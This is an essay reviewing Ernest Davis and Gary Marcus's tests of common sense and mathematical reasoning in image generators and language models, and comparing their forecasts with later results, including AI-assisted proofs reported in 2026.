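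Marcus and Alexander both expected the next model to be better but still make mistakes. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to succeed. They disagreed about what the mistakes meant. Marcus took them as evidence that the language models had no internal model of the world, and he thought more data would only hide this. Alexander replied that a five-year-old had scored 73 percent on the same questions, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3, and that nobody would say the child was missing some essential part of the mind. He gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

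Alexander argues persuasively that a list of failures cannot show that a method has reached its limit, especially when each new model shortens the list. But the Winograd results show that successes can also mislead, and Marcus and Davis made this point in *How Not to Test GPT-3* (February 2023). They were responding to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had claimed that GPT-3 could infer what people in stories were thinking. They objected that the standard psychological tests are so widely discussed that they were probably in the model's training data.

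Davis (2023), in *Tests of Awkward Questions*, tested a related claim that same month. He wrote six stories, each containing a question he did not consider awkward, and GPT-3 called the question awkward in five of them. Kosinski's estimate was that GPT-3 would make this mistake only 20 percent of the time, which would put the chance of five or more errors in six stories at less than one in 500. Davis inferred that his stories differed systematically from Kosinski's. His six stories were enough to show that the estimate did not apply to every reasonable set of stories.

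### Rabbits with four ears

Davis's image tests are better evidence on whether failures last, because he gave the same prompts to successive systems. He began with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave it 14 prompts, and for five of them at least one picture met the request (*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*). By October it was better at relations between objects, but Davis (2022) found a lasting weakness when he asked for things like a deer with two heads or a cat with human hands (*DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*). A month earlier, Marcus had described parts by their use, asking for a bicycle with "the parts that you push with your feet" in orange (*Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture*).

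The two sets contained 17 prompts in total. In 2022 only one was even partly successful, with two of four pictures showing a table with a glass top and wooden legs. Davis repeated all 17 in November 2024 with ChatGPT, then using DALL-E 3. He allowed three attempts at each prompt and explained the errors after each attempt. In *Don’t Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024) reported in December that 13 prompts had failed all three times, which they considered only a slight improvement. Davis later gave the number as 11. The full record is in Davis (2024), *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. When asked for a violin with no bridge, ChatGPT correctly wrote that the strings would lie flat against the body, but it still drew the bridge.

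Eight months later, Davis (2025) reran the same experiments and found that only four of the 17 prompts still failed, and that most of the wrong pictures were much closer to what he had asked for.

| Prompt | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Wrong three times | Right |
| Rabbit with human ears | Wrong three times | Right on second try |
| Violin with no bridge | Wrong three times | Right |
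| White bicycle with green wheels | Wrong three times | Right |
| Airplane with eagle's wings | Wrong three times | Wrong three times |
| White bicycle with no wheels | Wrong three times | Wrong three times, at the end because of the chain |

Davis labels both rounds "ChatGPT-4o", but the image generators were different. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with image generation built into GPT-4o. Marcus and Davis had written in December that new technology might be needed, and in a sense they were right. But the new generator was still a neural network trained on data, the kind of system they had said would not be enough by itself.

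The same generator won Alexander a bet. In June 2022 he had bet a reader $100 that within three years an image model would get at least three of five complicated scenes right, with ten tries at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and early models tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the best models got none of the five scenes right in June 2022, two in January 2024 and all five in June 2025. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but disputed that AI had mastered composition, which means building wholes out of parts. Alexander himself had found that a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline, and a raven holding a key, still failed.

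### After Davis's last rerun

The latest test in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* dates from July 2025, so his results do not cover the models of late 2026. Others have since tried similar prompts. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider with one particular leg missing. The generator removed a different leg, but this was the closest any model had come. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, found many errors in a labelled drawing of a bicycle, including a "rear brake" that was part of the luggage rack. He added that the average person couldn't complete the task either. The earlier request for four-eared rabbits was much easier, so the bicycle errors are weaker evidence about ordinary common sense.

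*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of research on image generators, finds that models which can handle negation, counting or spatial relations separately do far worse when a prompt combines them. It concludes that simply making the models larger will not solve this. Davis's early results agree with that conclusion, but the jump between his last two rounds suggests it may not apply to newer generators.

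The evidence on language models is also mixed. In one test, a model answers as a survey respondent and is scored on how well its judgments match those of a human population. Most models score below the median person, and some small ones do surprisingly well against much larger ones, so size alone does not seem to bring a model closer to what people regard as common sense. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus cites *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford, as proof that even models built for reasoning have major problems with reasoning. The review is good evidence that failures are varied, but weaker evidence of how often the newest models fail, because it collects studies of earlier ones.

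## How did Davis judge AI's mathematical ability, and how have those judgments fared?

Davis also used mathematics to test common sense, since a numerical answer is easier to grade than the end of a story. He was mainly interested in word problems, which pose a mathematical question through a situation described in ordinary language that a solver has to understand before calculating anything. Davis (2023) gives an example in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*. George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she gives him back half of her pennies. How much money does George have now?

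George can make 31 cents only from a quarter and six pennies, which leaves him with 61 cents. Harriet then has ten pennies and returns five, so he ends up with 66 cents. The solver also has to know that George no longer has the coins he gave away, a fact so obvious that people don't notice they are using it. In his revised version, which the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published in April 2024, Davis wrote that as of December 2023 no AI system could reliably solve problems like this one.

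### Three ways to solve a word problem

The simplest method is to ask a language model for the answer, which works as long as the mathematics is easy. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but solved only 21.3 percent of problems that combine two operations on one-digit numbers, such as (2+4)×6. In May 2023 Davis asked Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, how many marbles four children had between them. It correctly listed 5, 2, 3 and 2 but gave the total as 11 instead of 12.

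A model can also write a program that computes the answer. Drori and colleagues tried this on university mathematics problems with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and claimed 81 percent success. Davis called the figure "highly misleading". In one showcase example, the task was to find a derivative from the definition of a derivative, but the program simply called a library function. When a program gave a wrong answer, which the system could tell only from the answer key, it tried again with similar solved problems in the prompt. Davis also objected that the model writes the whole program before running any of it, so the program may have to handle hard cases that don't arise in the problem. For example, a small object obviously fits through a large round hole, but a program that also has to handle tight fits needs difficult geometry.

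The third method is to translate the problem into formal logic for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. Wu and colleagues tried this on competition problems, using the proof checker Isabelle, and 25 percent of the translations were perfect. Davis found a mistake in one that they had marked as correct. In the problem, Annie and Barbara meet halfway between their locations on a map, at (3.5, −3), and walk straight up to Charlie at (3.5, 2), a distance of 5. The translation stated that Annie's and Barbara's original distances from Charlie add up to 5, when they add up to about 34. A proof checker cannot correct such a mistake, because it only checks a proof against the formal statement it receives.

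Davis objected that, with all three methods, the model could misread the situation before it started the mathematics. Training could even teach it to do so. One network had apparently learned to multiply when a problem contained "every" and divide when it contained "each", because that usually worked in its training data.

### The forecast

Despite these failures, Davis warned that it was "not a safe assumption" that a technology unable to count reliably to six would have little effect on mathematical research. He doubted that weak common sense would matter much for building systems that prove statements in pure mathematics, provided the statements were in formal notation. He pointed out that chess programs play very well without being able to name a fork or discuss an article in a chess journal.

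Davis did expect common sense to matter in applied mathematics. Nobody can prove from first principles that a gravitational wave detector works, because understanding the device takes everyday knowledge of its parts as well as physics. In biology, medicine and the social sciences, a researcher has to judge which parts of a mathematical model correspond to reality and which are simplifications. He also thought common sense was important for teaching mathematics and explaining it to non-experts. He conjectured, with "much less confidence", that AI would have trouble reading articles written by mathematicians, especially proofs that rely on visual intuition.

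### The same 105 problems, twice

In the summer of 2023, Davis tested GPT-4 with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was on leave at OpenAI. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the project an "adversarial collaboration" and wrote that they both saw the same glass, but Davis mostly looked at the empty half.

In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) describe 105 original problems at high school and college level. Davis wrote 32 numerical problems with arbitrary details, such as the gravitational force between a gold shell and a copper one, and 53 that need no calculation. Aaronson wrote 20 numerical problems that someone might be curious about. GPT-4 attempted every problem once with Wolfram Alpha and once with Code Interpreter, which let it write and run Python programs. Davis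 and Aaronson finished the problems before they had any experience with either combination, so they could not have chosen problems because GPT-4 failed them, as Davis and Marcus had done with GPT-3.

In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He found a significant improvement, though the model still often had trouble with spatial reasoning (Davis 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*).

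| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 arbitrary numerical | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 without calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 of greater interest | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| All 105, in percent | 51 | 55 | 86 |

Random guessing would have earned about 22.6 points on the 53 problems without calculation, so GPT-4's scores there are less impressive than they look.

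Some of GPT-4's errors came from trouble with its tools. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times without getting the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without help. Other errors were in physics. One problem was to find the speed of a salt molecule with the same kinetic energy as a moving block of zinc. GPT-4 used a formula that ignores relativity and got a speed about 88,000 times that of light. With Code Interpreter, it identified this result as impossible but raised the possibility that the problem contained a mistake.

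It was also weak on questions that people answer by picturing a scene. With either tool, it wrongly answered no when asked whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could live 100 miles apart. But it correctly calculated the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in arithmetic modulo 2, and in a problem on radioactive decay it accounted for something Davis had overlooked. Davis and Aaronson guessed that it performed overall at the level of a middling undergraduate, but with strengths and weaknesses unlike a student's.

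### A rock in a cylinder of water

One of the problems also appears in Davis's paper on word problems. A cylindrical container is 8 cm across and 20 cm high on the inside. You pour in 200 cubic centimeters of water and then place a solid rock cube, 4 cm on a side, flat on the bottom. How high is the water?

The solution in Davis and Aaronson (2024), in *“Arbitrary Numerical” Science Problems*, first fills the space around the cube and then the space above it:

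- The area of the container's base is `π × 4² ≈ 50.27` square centimeters.
- The cube covers 16 of these, which leaves `50.27 − 16 = 34.27` for the water around it.
- Filling that space to the top of the cube takes `4 × 34.27 ≈ 137.06` cubic centimeters of water.
- The remaining `200 − 137.06 = 62.94` spreads over the full width above the cube and adds `62.94 / 50.27 ≈ 1.25` cm.

The water therefore stands `4 + 1.25 = 5.25` cm high. As a check, the water and rock together take up 264 cubic centimeters, and dividing this by the area of the base gives the same height.

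GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha correctly found the volume of the cube, 64 cubic centimeters, but then subtracted it from the volume of the water. It divided the remaining 136 by the area of the base and answered 2.72 cm. The water was already 3.98 cm high before the rock went in, so this answer implies that adding the rock lowered the water level. GPT-4 treated the rock as if it removed water instead of pushing it aside. A better calculator would not have helped, since the division was almost exactly right. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 answered 5.25 cm, so the failure does not show that the model was unable to represent the situation correctly.

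### How much a small set can show

Davis and Aaronson considered their scores "meaningless in themselves" because the choice of problems was arbitrary. Their web page for the project lists other studies with very different results. In one, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved all 13 introductory problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism when the researchers ran each problem ten times and took the most common answer. In another, a version that also checked its own work scored 84.3 percent on a benchmark of high school competition problems.

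A small set lets someone read every answer and find out what went wrong, as with the rock. Reusing it also compares models more fairly than two unrelated tests would. The rise from 55 to 86 percent is too large to be luck, although the problems and solutions had been online for a year by then and might have been in o1-preview's training data. Handmade problems can also contain their makers' mistakes. Davis and Aaronson had to drop one problem after discovering that its answer was an open research question, and a year after publication they noticed they had miscalculated the answer to another.

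In June 2025 Davis tested three versions of ChatGPT on 20 problems, only three of which came from the earlier set, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the table above. Davis (2025) reports in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* that o4-mini-high scored 65 percent without web search and about 83 percent with it, while o3 scored between 68 and 78 percent depending on partial credit. Davis guessed that a capable mathematics student in the second or third year of college would score 80 to 90 percent.

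The answers themselves are better evidence of progress. Davis had spent three hours on one proof, and all three versions found a much simpler one using a theorem of Cauchy's that he did not know. He described himself as "a notorious AI-skeptic who did his level best" to write problems that would confuse the models, and concluded that the best version had largely mastered mathematics at this level.

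Davis found one failure especially striking. The problem described two regions far apart, one on the left and one on the right. One line cuts both regions in half. A second line has a third of the left region and three quarters of the right region below it, so it must run lower than the first line somewhere in the left region and higher somewhere in the right. The two must therefore cross within the horizontal span that covers both regions, but all three versions answered that the lines could cross at any horizontal position.

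### From the Olympiad to research

In February 2025 Davis and Marcus wrote a post about AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems. Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists the post as "AlphaGeometry2: Impressive accomplishment, but still a long path ahead". AlphaGeometry2 and a second system, AlphaProof, had together reached the silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, but people had to translate the problems for them. Davis made this point in an undated poem, *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, and added that the systems had few spatial concepts and showed no sign of a mathematician's intuition. He judged AI mathematics "not a patch on human beings at the present date" but declined to guess how long that would last, and said it might be less than a decade.

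In April, Davis and Marcus (2025) discussed a test of six leading language models on that year's USA Math Olympiad in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. Researchers had given the models the problems within hours of the exam, so the models could hardly have seen the solutions in training. Experts graded the proofs, and Davis and Marcus called the results "dismal". In May, according to his *Surveys and commentary*, Davis commented on AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that discovers algorithms by repeatedly rewriting and testing programs.

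In July 2025, unreleased systems from OpenAI and DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called this "awfully impressive" and granted that the systems were far stronger than the public models, the best of which had averaged 13 points. They also pointed out that 26 of the 630 human contestants had scored higher.

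Davis and Marcus's main factual claim about research was that AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They added that neither company had explained why its system worked so well, and inferred that there was little reason to assume the methods would work on other kinds of problems. They wrote that only time would tell whether the results would matter for mathematical research. They were much bolder about a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that there would be AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which they called "pure fantasy".

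Many mathematicians were cautious too. That same month, Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

### The proofs of 2026

Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (*Understanding AI*, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Bostrom had used the hypothesis as an example of a goal for a superintelligence. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero has real part 1/2. The proof was 17 million lines long and written for the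 proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The claim about the Robbins conjecture was out of date by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about how many pairs in a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

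Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so that proof may not count as autonomous, but OpenAI credited the unit distance result to its model.

The prediction about Schmidt holds up a little better if one takes his deadline literally. He spoke before the July 2025 Olympiad, so his year was over by July 2026, and one could argue that a single strong result in May did not yet make a world-class mathematician. But that result already showed that his forecast was not a fantasy, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November showed that Davis and Marcus had been badly wrong about how close such systems were.

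Their report on the USA Math Olympiad fairly described the models available in April 2025, and they were right to test on fresh problems to rule out memorized solutions. By the same reasoning, the answer to the unit distance problem is evidence of AI's ability, because it was new and so could not have been in the training data.

Davis's older forecast about pure mathematics has held up much better. In 2023, when chatbots still miscounted marbles, he refused to infer from such errors that AI was far from important mathematical research. The unit distance problem and the Riemann hypothesis also nearly meet his condition that the problem should be in formal notation, since each has a short, exact statement that doesn't require working out what situation it describes. His explanation, that a system can do this work without much common sense, is harder to confirm. Such results would show this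 only if the models that produced them lacked common sense, and the models of 2026 may have far more of it than GPT-4 had.

As of May 2026, the newest item on Davis's list of experiments was from July 2025, and his last known views on AI mathematics date from that month. These two results are weak evidence on his tentative conjecture about reading mathematical articles, because finding a proof is a different task from following someone else's. Neither tests his forecast about applied mathematics, where someone first has to turn a real situation into the right equations. His last set of problems comes closer. One problem places a satellite directly above a point at 40 degrees north and asks when it will next cross the plane through that circle of latitude. The plane cuts through the earth and extends into space, so a satellite high above the ground crosses it at a different moment than it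 passes over the 40th parallel. All three versions of ChatGPT treated the two moments as the same.
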